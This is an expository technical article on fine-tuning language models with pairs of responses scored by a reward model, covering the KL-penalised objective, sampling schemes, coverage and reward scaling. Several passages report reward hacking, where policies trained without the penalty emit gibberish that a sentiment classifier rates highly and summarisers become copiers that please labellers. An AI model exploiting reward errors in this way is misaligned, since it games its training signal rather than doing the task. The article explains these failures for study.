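# Fine-tuning language models on pairs of responses scored by a reward model

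## The training loop and the objective behind it

Fine-tuning on scored pairs is a family of methods for changing how a pretrained language model answers prompts. The model generates two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, scores the quality of each. An optimiser uses the two scores to adjust the language model's parameters so that the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The procedure belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the reward model usually learns its scores from people's judgements. It is often discussed alongside proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in the early RLHF systems, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs labelled only with which response is preferred.

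### The probability of a response

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and whatever tokens it has produced so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, it draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a complete response y is therefore a product over its tokens t1 to tn:

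π(y|x) = π(t1|x) × π(t2|x, t1) × … × π(tn|x, t1, …, tn−1)

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and each complete response counts as one action.

Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09, and the logs −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11 add up to −2.41. Only the sum is workable for responses of realistic length, because 200 tokens at 0.5 each give a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ but a log-probability of about −139. A long response has a tiny probability simply because it is long, so the raw probability is a poor measure of quality, and most of the methods compare it with the probability that another model gives to the same text.

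That comparison requires little compute. Generating a response takes one step per token, but a single forward pass through a model gives the log-probability of every token in an existing response. Any model with the same vocabulary can do this, even for text it did not generate.

### Where the starting policy comes from

Two earlier stages produce the model that enters the loop. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which such a model may follow a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, then trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. The loss is still next-token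 prediction, but it counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts. According to Lambert, this stage took roughly 10,000 examples in the standard recipe when ChatGPT came out, and about a million in Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024.

Papers on reward-based fine-tuning often call their starting model "pre-trained", which usually means it has been through instruction tuning as well as pre-training. For example, *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method that fits the policy to reward differences, starts from the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The order of the stages matters because the loop can only reinforce what the policy already produces at least occasionally. If neither of two responses answers the question, the gap between their scores carries little information about answering.

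A frozen copy of this starting model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

### What the training maximises

Most of the methods share one objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is over prompts x from a dataset and responses y sampled from the policy π. The function r is the reward model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence.

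This objective reached language models in roughly its present form with Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who took the penalty over from earlier work on dialogue and music generation. They folded it into the reward, so that each sampled response earns

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

and the average of R is the objective above. Since the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, an implementation can also charge the penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes that as common practice, with the reward model's score arriving only at the last token.

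The reward term alone would push the policy towards whatever text scores highest, but the reward model has learned from a limited sample of ordinary responses and can be badly wrong about other text. Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty when they trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a way that a sentiment classifier would rate as positive. Whatever the passage, the policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave this output a mean score of about +8, which corresponds to 99.97% positive. When the researchers replaced the penalty with a bonus for randomness, the policy produced different gibberish with about the same score.

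A bug in the same project showed that the penalty kept the text readable but had no bearing on whether it was good. A change to the code reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Together, the two errors made the model seek out the lowest-rated text while still staying near natural language. Because the instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening.

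If β = 0.1 and the policy always gives one particular 200-token response, to which the reference assigns the probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ from the earlier example, the divergence is 139 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). The penalty is then 13.9, which is very large if good and bad responses differ by one or two points of reward. The penalty for narrowing the range of responses is much smaller. A policy that drops responses making up half of the reference's probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and a penalty of about 0.07. The penalty therefore strongly discourages text that is extremely improbable under the reference, but discourages a loss of variety fairly weakly.

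For any one prompt, the objective has an exact solution: the reference probability of each response is multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With a very large β, this is the reference policy again. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference can produce. The rescaling is infeasible for a real language model because it requires a sum over every possible response, so training approaches the solution by sampling and may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of the ideal policy on their sentiment task by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, their trained policy fell well short of that reward at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

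Practitioners choose β largely by trial and error. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. They also found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. So in some experiments they fixed the distance instead, at 6 or 10 nats, and let a controller raise or lower β by at most 2% per step to hold it there.

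Lambert notes that many pipelines that train models to reason now switch off the penalty. These mostly replace the reward model with a check on whether the answer is correct, which presumably leaves less room for gibberish to score well. The case for the penalty still holds with a learned reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto narrow responses that exploit the reward model's errors, which is the same reason the 2019 experiment supplied.

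### Why the score cannot flow back through the text

The score cannot be differentiated with respect to the policy's parameters, as an ordinary loss can, because a sampling step comes between them. The policy outputs probabilities, a random draw turns them into a token, and the reward model receives only the token. Suppose a small change in a parameter raises the probability of the word "blue" from 0.40 to 0.41. Nearly always, the same word is drawn as before and the score stays the same; occasionally, a different word is drawn and the score jumps, so there is no gradient to follow. The reward function itself also need not be differentiable. Gao and colleagues require only that it can be queried, and mention a word-overlap measure as one possibility.

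The way round is that the average reward is smooth in the parameters even though any single draw is not. For a fixed prompt the average is the sum over all responses of π(y|x) × r(x, y), and only π depends on the parameters. Because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the sum becomes

∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x)]

which is again an average over the policy's own samples, so a batch of sampled responses can estimate it. The response now counts as fixed text and its score as a fixed number. Differentiation passes only through the log-probability, which an ordinary forward pass supplies. The formula also holds with R in place of r. R contains π itself, which adds a term −β∇log π(y|x), but that term averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

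All the losses in the comparison, including those not described as policy-gradient methods, treat the responses as fixed and differentiate their log-probabilities.

### One pass of the loop

With pairs, a single pass goes as follows.

1. Draw a prompt x from the dataset.
2. Let the policy write two responses, y1 and y2.
3. Let the reward model score both, and take the reward difference Δr = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).
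4. Run both responses through the policy and the reference policy to get their log-probabilities, and form the log-ratio difference h = log[π(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)] − log[π(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x)].
5. Compute a loss from these quantities and change the policy's parameters to reduce it.
6. Go back to the first step with the changed policy.

In practice each step handles a batch of prompts, and some methods collect a large set of scored pairs before they update anything.

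The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the policy towards y1 over y2. Several of the losses depend on the policy only through h, which makes them easy to compare. The reference is frozen, so the gradient of h is the gradient of log π(y1|x) − log π(y2|x). By the chain rule, the update for each of these losses is that gradient multiplied by a single number, the gradient weight. This weight determines how strongly a pair shifts the policy, and whether towards y1 or y2.

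This loop keeps three networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy and the reward model. Only the policy changes. PPO normally adds a fourth, the critic, which learns alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come. Gao and colleagues consider this one of PPO's main drawbacks, since each of the four networks can have billions of parameters. Critics are becoming less common, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) lists several recent methods that replace the critic by comparing each response with others to the same prompt.

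Methods also differ in which policy they use as the reference. Gao and colleagues measure divergence from the previous iteration's policy, with a constant 1/η where others have β. This keeps each update small, but the formula by itself does not keep the policy near its starting point, and many small updates can add up to a large change.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, sampled four responses to each prompt and asked people to pick the best. They fitted a reward model to these choices, then used PPO to train the policy on responses scored one at a time. They compared responses only when fitting the reward model, whereas the paired methods also compare them in the policy update. The reward model allowed them to train the policy on two million scored responses using at most 60,000 human labels.

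On the two style tasks, 5,000 human comparisons were enough for labellers to prefer the tuned model to the original about 86% of the time. On summarisation, the policies became what the paper calls "smart copiers". The model trained with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, yet labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones by wide margins. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers may have used it as a quick check of accuracy. Training raised the reward model's score, but no choice of loss can ensure that a higher score means a better summary.

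### The worked example

One small case will serve to compare the losses. The prompt asks why the sky is blue. Response A, in the role of y1, gives a correct explanation in two sentences; response B, in the role of y2, is vague and wanders off. The inputs are these:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Score of response A, r(A) | 1.5 |
| Score of response B, r(B) | 0.5 |
| Reward difference, Δr | 1 |
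| Strength of the penalty, β | 0.1 |
| Log-ratio difference at the start, h | 0 |

h is zero because the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference, which makes both log-ratios zero regardless of the responses' probabilities. The scores are easiest to read on the scale that Ziegler and colleagues used, where the scores of the reference policy's responses have mean 0 and variance 1. On that scale, response A is 1.5 standard deviations above the reference's average and B is 0.5 above it. The pair records only that A is better than B, not that both are better than average.

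*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the scores and β by the same positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, scores of 15 and 5 with β = 1 give the same optimal policy as scores of 1.5 and 0.5 with β = 0.1. However, the gradient of the objective is ten times as large with the larger values, so plain gradient descent would need one-tenth the learning rate to take the same steps.

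## Generating the two responses

In the worked example, responses A and B were given. In a real run, the sampling scheme determines which responses the reward model scores, and therefore which comparisons the policy can learn from.

### Drawing a pair

The most basic setting is the temperature, which divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. At temperature 1, the draws follow the policy's own distribution. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 turns them into 0.67 and 0.33. A low temperature therefore tends to give two similar responses, while a high one gives more variety but also more bad text. The policy-gradient formula assumes that the responses come from π, the policy being trained. At any temperature other than 1, they come from a different distribution, which makes training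 slightly off-policy unless the code applies the same temperature when it computes log-probabilities.

Generation stops when a response reaches the length limit, even if the response is unfinished. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, limited summaries of Reddit posts to 53 tokens. That is enough for a sentence or two, but most explanations would be cut off. If only one response in a pair reaches the limit, the difference in reward may be partly due to the missing ending.

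By default, Gao and colleagues draw the first response, y1, from the current policy and the second, y2, from a "base distribution", which can be the same policy or a fixed source such as an instruction-tuning dataset. A fixed source can supply good answers that the policy would almost never write, but only the policy's own samples expose its current mistakes. In most of their experiments, both responses come from the current policy.

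Some schemes generate more than two responses and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. In one experiment by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt for this purpose, which takes five generations per pair instead of two. If scores are normally distributed with variance 1, the expected gap between the best and worst of five is about 2.3, compared with 1.1 for two random draws. After one round, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, rose from 22.9% to 48.3%. Gao and colleagues report that the wider gap helps, but their results table has no run with random pairs from the same model, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the pairing. Picking the highest of five scores also favours responses that the reward model overrates.

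The last choice is how often to generate new responses. Gao and colleagues used batches of 32 in their other chat experiment, but in the best-and-worst experiment they generated pairs for the entire dataset before each of three rounds. The later rounds added little. The AlpacaEval figure reached 50.0% and then fell to 49.7%, while the score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 34.5 to 30.0 between the first round and the third. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training data.

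### Why both responses answer the same prompt

The rescaling in the objective's exact solution divides by a sum over all possible responses, usually written Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Both responses answer the same prompt, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so subtracting the equation for y2 from the equation for y1 removes Z(x) and leaves Δr = βh. In the worked example, the optimal policy has h = 10. If the prompts were different, the difference between two unknown constants would remain. Prompts also vary in difficulty, so a lazy answer to an easy question may outscore the best possible answer to a hard one, and comparing the two would not teach the policy how to answer either.

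If sampling produces the same text twice, log π(y1|x) − log π(y2|x) is zero for all parameter values, so its gradient is zero and the pair provides no training signal. Near-duplicates are almost as uninformative, because any opening tokens they share cancel and only the text after the first difference contributes. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) assume that every prompt has candidates that differ enough in the model's own features. Without such candidates, some directions in parameter space can't be learned, however many comparisons people label.

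A loss that fits Δr can use a pair of different responses with equal scores. Δr = 0 means that the policy should keep the reference's odds between the two responses, so the loss pulls h back if it has drifted. A loss that needs a winner has to either discard the pair or break the tie at random, which adds noise.

### Coverage

Let μ be the distribution that supplies the responses, and π a policy that training might reach or aim for. Coverage is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses. A coverage of C means that, for some prompt, π produces some response C times as often as μ does. If a model's average squared error is ε on responses from μ, it can be as high as Cε on responses from π.

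Suppose A and B are the only possible responses and the reference gives A once in a thousand draws. With Δr = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(10), or about 22,000, and gives A with probability 0.957. The coverage ratio for the optimal policy when sampling from the reference is then 957, and only about one sampled pair in 500 contains both responses. The ratio would be 2 if the reference gave A half the time, and infinite if it never gave A.

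Sampling from the current policy makes this less of a problem as training proceeds. Once A reaches 10%, the ratio is below 10 and 18% of pairs contain both responses. Reaching that point still depends on sampling A early in training.

Best-and-worst pairing also has a weakness in coverage. Worst-of-N sampling does strictly cover the current policy, as Gao and colleagues note, but it rarely produces the best responses. A top-scoring response with probability p is the worst of five only if all five draws produce it, which has probability p⁵. The ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under worst-of-five sampling is therefore 1/p⁴, which is 16 at p = 0.5 and 100 million at p = 0.01, so the good responses have to come from the best-of-five half of the pair.

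### Why a fixed set of pairs gives a weaker guarantee

Song and colleagues compare the coverage that DPO needs when trained on a fixed dataset with the coverage that RLHF needs when it samples responses during training. Their global condition limits the ratio of a policy's response probabilities to the reference's for every possible policy, while their local condition limits it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. They prove that DPO needs the global condition and that the local one is enough for RLHF.

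Their counterexample has three responses. As a numerical example, suppose the reference policy gives the first two responses half the time each and never gives the third. The first two both have a true reward of 0, so the reference is already the best policy. Now take a policy whose implicit reward, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is −0.01 for both. The implicit reward is the reward that a policy behaves as if it had been trained on, and here it is wrong by only 0.01. With β = 0.1, the policy gives each of these two responses with probability 0.452 and the third, which no training pair contains, with probability 0.095. The two implicit rewards are equal, as the true rewards are, so the DPO loss is as low as it can be. But the KL divergence from the reference is infinite, and so is the penalty in the objective.

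RLHF samples from the policy, so it would soon draw the third response and apply the penalty to it. The proof also assumes that the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, which caps the divergence of the RLHF policy at 2R/β. If the scores were unbounded, the same counterexample would apply to RLHF too. Song and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because implementations usually clip or normalise rewards.

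A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite case cannot occur. But if the reference gives some 200-token response a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, the global ratio is at least 10⁶⁰, and a guarantee that includes that factor is worthless. The guarantee for RLHF may not be tight either. With R = 2 and β = 0.1 it allows a divergence of 40 nats, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that ratios can grow exponentially within such a limit. The theorems compare worst cases, so they cannot be used to predict how much DPO will lose on a particular dataset.

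In the same paper, Song and colleagues test the mechanism more directly with their method, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unscored samples. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. The fresh samples added no information about quality, so the gain presumably came from keeping the policy near the reference.

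### Which pairs to keep

When responses are cheap, it is natural to generate many and train on the most useful pairs. Researchers disagree about which those are.

One popular rule keeps pairs with a large explicit margin, |Δr|. Another keeps pairs with a small implicit margin, |βh|, on the grounds that the policy has not yet learned to tell the two responses apart. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that the rules often conflict because both margins can be large or both small. They subtract the implicit margin from the explicit one and keep the pairs with the largest difference, which is roughly how much the policy still has to learn. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models on the top 40% of an existing dataset, about 24,000 pairs. Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher on the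 two models than with a random 40%, and Arena-Hard win rates were 4.7 and 7.1 points higher.

Using absolute values in the rule can keep mislabelled pairs from ranking highly. In one pair, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the policy's margin was 5.5 in favour of the right one. A signed difference gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, which would put the pair near the top of the list. With absolute values, the difference is 0.7, below the corresponding average of 1.3. However, the rule also discards pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong and the reward model is right. Before training, h is zero for every pair, so Huang and colleagues replaced the log-ratio with the log-probability per token.

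Han and colleagues consider people labelling pairs on a fixed budget, before anyone knows Δr. They show that the shortfall of a DPO-trained policy from the optimum is proportional to

(1/n) × trace(I × Σ⁺)

where n is the number of labelled pairs. The matrix I measures how strongly the policy's output depends on each direction in parameter space. Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction, and Σ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse. Σ is an average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of βh, so near-duplicates add almost nothing to it. The best design chooses pairs that make the trace small.

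In simulations, this design did much better than choosing pairs at random. Choosing responses in proportion to their reference probability did poorly and hardly improved with more labels. With GPT-2-large on film reviews and only 175 comparisons, the design gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than an arbitrary selection did. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on a selected half or 60% of a pool of 160,800 dialogue comparisons also beat one trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size, as judged by GPT-4.1. These results are evidence against concentrating on the most probable candidates once the pool exists, but not against sampling from the policy, since the candidates in the film-review experiment were themselves sampled from the reference model.

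Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, are more sceptical of selecting pairs. They tested selection in online DPO, which samples responses during training, has a judge pick the better one and applies the DPO loss. Their active rule first picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. With models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, the rule gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

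Gemma-2B on a harmlessness task was an exception. With one judge, random selection lowered its average score on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs, while active selection left it unchanged. The spread suggests that a few runs with random selection collapsed and that active selection avoided this.

The title of Oh and colleagues' paper is broader than its evidence, because they tested only one rule. That rule selects pairs with large implicit margins, whereas Huang and colleagues' rule selects pairs with small ones, so a null result for the first is not evidence against the second. Huang and colleagues' rule is also more relevant to training on scored pairs, because it uses the scores. Their 40% test used a fixed dataset, and selection may help less with fresh samples from the current policy. But they also ran a test over several rounds, in which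 the current policy generated new responses before each round. With selected pairs added to the training data, the policy improved from round to round and stayed ahead of one given unselected pairs. Only the selected pairs came from rewritten prompts, so selection may not explain the whole gain. Han and colleagues' saving matters mainly when people supply the labels, since a reward model can score every response with little compute.

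### What sampling does over many rounds

Better sampling can speed up learning, but it can also change what the policy learns. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows this for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. In IPO, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(w/β), where w is that response's average chance of beating a response drawn from μ. The probability of a response therefore depends on which responses it is compared with.

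Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C every time. Although A beats both of the others, B scores higher if μ draws the three equally often, because its average win rate against responses drawn from μ is 0.63 and A's is 0.57. If μ draws A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%, A scores higher, with 0.56 to B's 0.51.

This cannot happen in the same way when preferences follow from a difference between two scores. Chen and colleagues note that some losses then have the same optimum under every sampling distribution that includes all responses. The same is true of a loss that fits Δr exactly. Sampling still affects how well a finite run approximates that optimum.

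Chen and colleagues train in repeated rounds, with each round's policy supplying part of the next round's samples and part of its reference. This brings further problems. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can keep shifting between responses without settling. If they have a consistent order, it can collapse onto the single best response. Sampling more from the current policy, updating more aggressively and letting the reference follow the policy more closely all increase both risks.

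A fixed reward model gives each response one number, so its scores cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The policy can still collapse if the reference is always the previous policy, because each round then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is A's reward minus B's. With Δr = 1 and β = 1, ten rounds multiply the odds by exp(10), the same total change as with a fixed reference and β = 0.1, and an eleventh round increases them further.

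Chen and colleagues tested the theory on small preference tables derived from human ratings, each covering four responses. Of these tables, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 had a consistent order. They ran 3,000 rounds on each table and saw both effects. They trained no language model for these simulations, and they compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, which can itself create cycles. Real pipelines may stop after a few rounds, as Gao and colleagues did after three, so collapse on this scale is a risk mainly for long runs.

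### Training on old samples

Chen and colleagues suggest mixing in samples from a fixed source to keep training stable. Engineers also accept samples that do not come from the current policy because doing so speeds up training. If generation and training alternate, hardware sits idle, and Lambert notes that one slow answer can hold up a batch. Asynchronous systems run generation and training at the same time on separate processors, so the policy trains on responses from an earlier version of itself.

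In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much training on responses from an older policy harms learning. They generated N batches of responses at once, then made one update on each batch before generating more. With N = 1, every response comes from the current policy, while with N = 64, the last update uses responses from a policy 63 updates old. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using 256 updates on 512 samples each, and used a separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement.

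PPO did best at N = 1, barely changed at N = 2 and then got steadily worse. It kept the same trade-off between win rate and divergence but moved along it more slowly. Online DPO was much more robust to increases in N and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64. To check whether using two responses per prompt explained this, Noukhovitch and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the better of two samples. That method was not robust, so they suggest that online DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a better response with a worse one. Larger policies were also more robust to old samples, but larger reward models did not help.

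Fresh samples gave the best results, but 256 updates with a fixed reference measure how fast a policy learns. Chen and colleagues ask where it ends up after many rounds, so these results do not necessarily conflict with their advice.

Noukhovitch and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter chatbot asynchronously was about 40% faster than training it synchronously, with the same final quality in GPT-4 evaluations.

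Later work deals mostly with policy-gradient methods on reasoning tasks. These methods often correct for old samples by weighting each one by π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), the same kind of ratio that defines coverage. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few samples with huge weights dominate the update. They lower the learning rate when this happens and report stable training on samples up to 128 steps old. The DPO loss has no such weights, so it avoids this particular problem.

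Training on old samples does not always reduce performance. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports an off-policy method that equals or beats group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on competition mathematics and coding. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt. A system can also generate responses and train in parallel without using old samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes one that trains on finished responses while it generates others, and keeps every response on-policy.

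Comparing responses requires waiting until all of them are finished. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO cannot update the model until every response in a group is ready, so the early ones go stale. With pairs, only two responses have to finish, but a short response must still be held until a longer one is done.

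## What the reward model's scores mean

The rules for choosing pairs use the reward model's scores as given, but those scores have no natural unit. The meaning of a score of 1.5 depends on the comparisons used to train the reward model and on the loss used to fit it.

### Training on comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with a different output. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a small linear layer converts the network's internal representation of the last token into one number, the score. The input is the prompt and response together, so the score can depend on anything in either.

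The reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another language model has picked the better response, y_w, over the worse one, y_l. Labels from a model cost much less, but Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that such models tend to prefer their own output and to favour a response because of its position. The reward model can learn these biases along with the preferences.

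The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects choices to scores. It gives each response a positive strength, and the probability that a response wins is its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as exp(r) gives

P(y1 beats y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))] = σ(Δr)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. In the worked example Δr = 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the reward model predicts that labellers would choose response A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 corresponds to 50%, and a difference of 3 to 95%.

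Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

When the reward model scores response A one point higher than response B (Δr = 1), the loss is 0.31 if a labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B. Each choice shifts Δr in favour of the chosen response, with a gradient equal in size to the probability the model gave to the other response. That gradient is 0.27 when the labeller picks A and 0.73 when the labeller picks B. The two cancel on average when labellers pick A 73% of the time, so Δr settles at the log-odds of labellers picking A over B.

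If every labeller picks response A over response B, no label pushes the difference between their scores back down, so it keeps growing for as long as training continues. Lambert reports that most practitioners train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more than one pass can help.

Some variants of the loss change what a difference between two scores means. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference, based on how strongly labellers preferred one response. If labellers rate two responses 5 and 2, the margin is 3, and the loss becomes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − 3). The margin pushes the scores further apart, so σ(Δr) is no longer the predicted share of votes. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because it helped less with scale.

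### Why only differences within a prompt count

Take any function δ(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + δ(x)

Like Z(x), δ(x) cancels in the difference r′(x, y_w) − r′(x, y_l), so the loss is unchanged for every pair, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish r from r′. If δ(x) = 10, for example, responses A and B score 11.5 and 10.5 instead of 1.5 and 0.5, but the predicted preference for A is still 73%.

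In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount δ that depends on the prompt. They conclude that scores should not be compared across prompts, since a suitable δ can reverse any such comparison. Normalising all scores to mean 0, as Ziegler and colleagues did, shifts every score by the same constant, whatever the prompt. A score of 1.5 therefore places a response above the average over all prompts, but not necessarily above the average response to its own prompt.

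Adding a constant to all of the reward model's scores leaves the loss unchanged because the model is trained on comparisons. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which learn from responses individually labelled as correct or incorrect. Adding a constant to their outputs would change the predicted probability that a response is correct, and therefore the loss.

Adding the same amount δ(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x does not change the best policy either. In the exact solution of the objective, this shift multiplies the weight of every response to x by exp(δ(x)/β), and normalizing the weights into probabilities cancels that factor. The shift can still change the path that training takes.

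### What a shift does to each update

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of prompts and responses, their pairwise policy-gradient algorithm, P3O, and DPO with labels drawn from the reward model each make identical updates under equivalent rewards. Both depend on the scores only through Δr, the difference between the two responses' scores. PPO does not have this property if its value network, the critic, starts with the same parameters under both rewards.

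The proof is easiest to follow when the whole response counts as one action. PPO then weights the response by its advantage, r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the value network's prediction. Adding δ(x) to the reward leaves the advantage unchanged only if V(x) also rises by δ(x), which has not happened by the first update. If V(x) = 1 for the question about the sky, A and B have advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, so the update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the advantages to 10.5 and 9.5, so the update pushes both probabilities up, and it pushes B, the vague answer, almost as strongly as A, the correct one.

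Full PPO computes an advantage for each token and passes the final score back along the response with a decay factor λγ. A shift in the score is multiplied by (λγ)^k at a token k steps before the last one. When λγ is 0.95, a common setting, 36% of the shift remains 20 tokens from the end and 0.6% remains 100 tokens from the end. An uncorrected shift therefore distorts the updates to the last tokens most.

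The theorem proves that the updates differ, but not that training produces a worse policy. In the one-action case without clipping, the extra term δ(x)∇log π(y|x) averages to zero over the policy's own responses, as the penalty's −β∇log π(y|x) term does. The shift then adds noise rather than a consistent error, although the noise can be large when a batch contains only one or two responses per prompt.

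A well-fitted value network removes most of this noise. Once V(x) rises to 11, the advantages in the example are 0.5 and −0.5 again. But the network has to learn the shift for every prompt, including those that rarely appear in training, and any error remains in the advantage. Wu and colleagues' experiments compare whole algorithms, so they do not show how much of PPO's weaker performance came from shifts.

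Normalising over a batch is less effective. Suppose a batch contains A and B, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and two responses to another prompt, with scores of 11.5 and 10.5. Subtracting the batch mean of 6 gives −4.5, −5.5, 5.5 and 4.5. The good answer to the first prompt now has a negative score, and the poor answer to the second has a positive one. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 5, also shrinks the difference within each prompt from 1 to 0.2. Subtracting each prompt's own mean instead avoids both problems. With two responses, it leaves Δr/2 and −Δr/2, which stay the same if a constant is added to both scores.

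### What the scale does

Unlike the shift, the scale of the scores is not arbitrary. Doubling every score would raise the predicted preference for A from 73% to 88%, and the loss would penalise this if labellers chose A 73% of the time. The score difference Δr measures how consistently labellers prefer one response, so it can be large even when the responses differ in a way that hardly matters, such as a typo that nearly everyone would rather not see.

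Normalising the scores changes their unit. If the raw scores had a standard deviation of 2, a normalised difference of 1 is a raw difference of 2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.88. The worked example's probability of 0.73 is correct only if its scores are still on the scale of the Bradley-Terry loss.

In a policy-gradient update on a pair, the gradient weight is proportional to the score difference Δr, so doubling the scores doubles the weight. It also raises the optimal h from 10 to 20, just as halving β would. A loss that uses only which response scored higher is unaffected by the scale of the scores.

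Engineers often clip scores to stop a few extreme values from dominating an update. Clipping at 1 would turn A's 1.5 into 1 and reduce Δr to 0.5. If both scores were first raised by 10, both would be clipped to 1 and Δr would be 0. Clipping each score therefore makes Δr depend on δ(x) again, while clipping the difference does not. Wu and colleagues list reward normalisation, scaling and clipping among the factors that can make PPO unstable.

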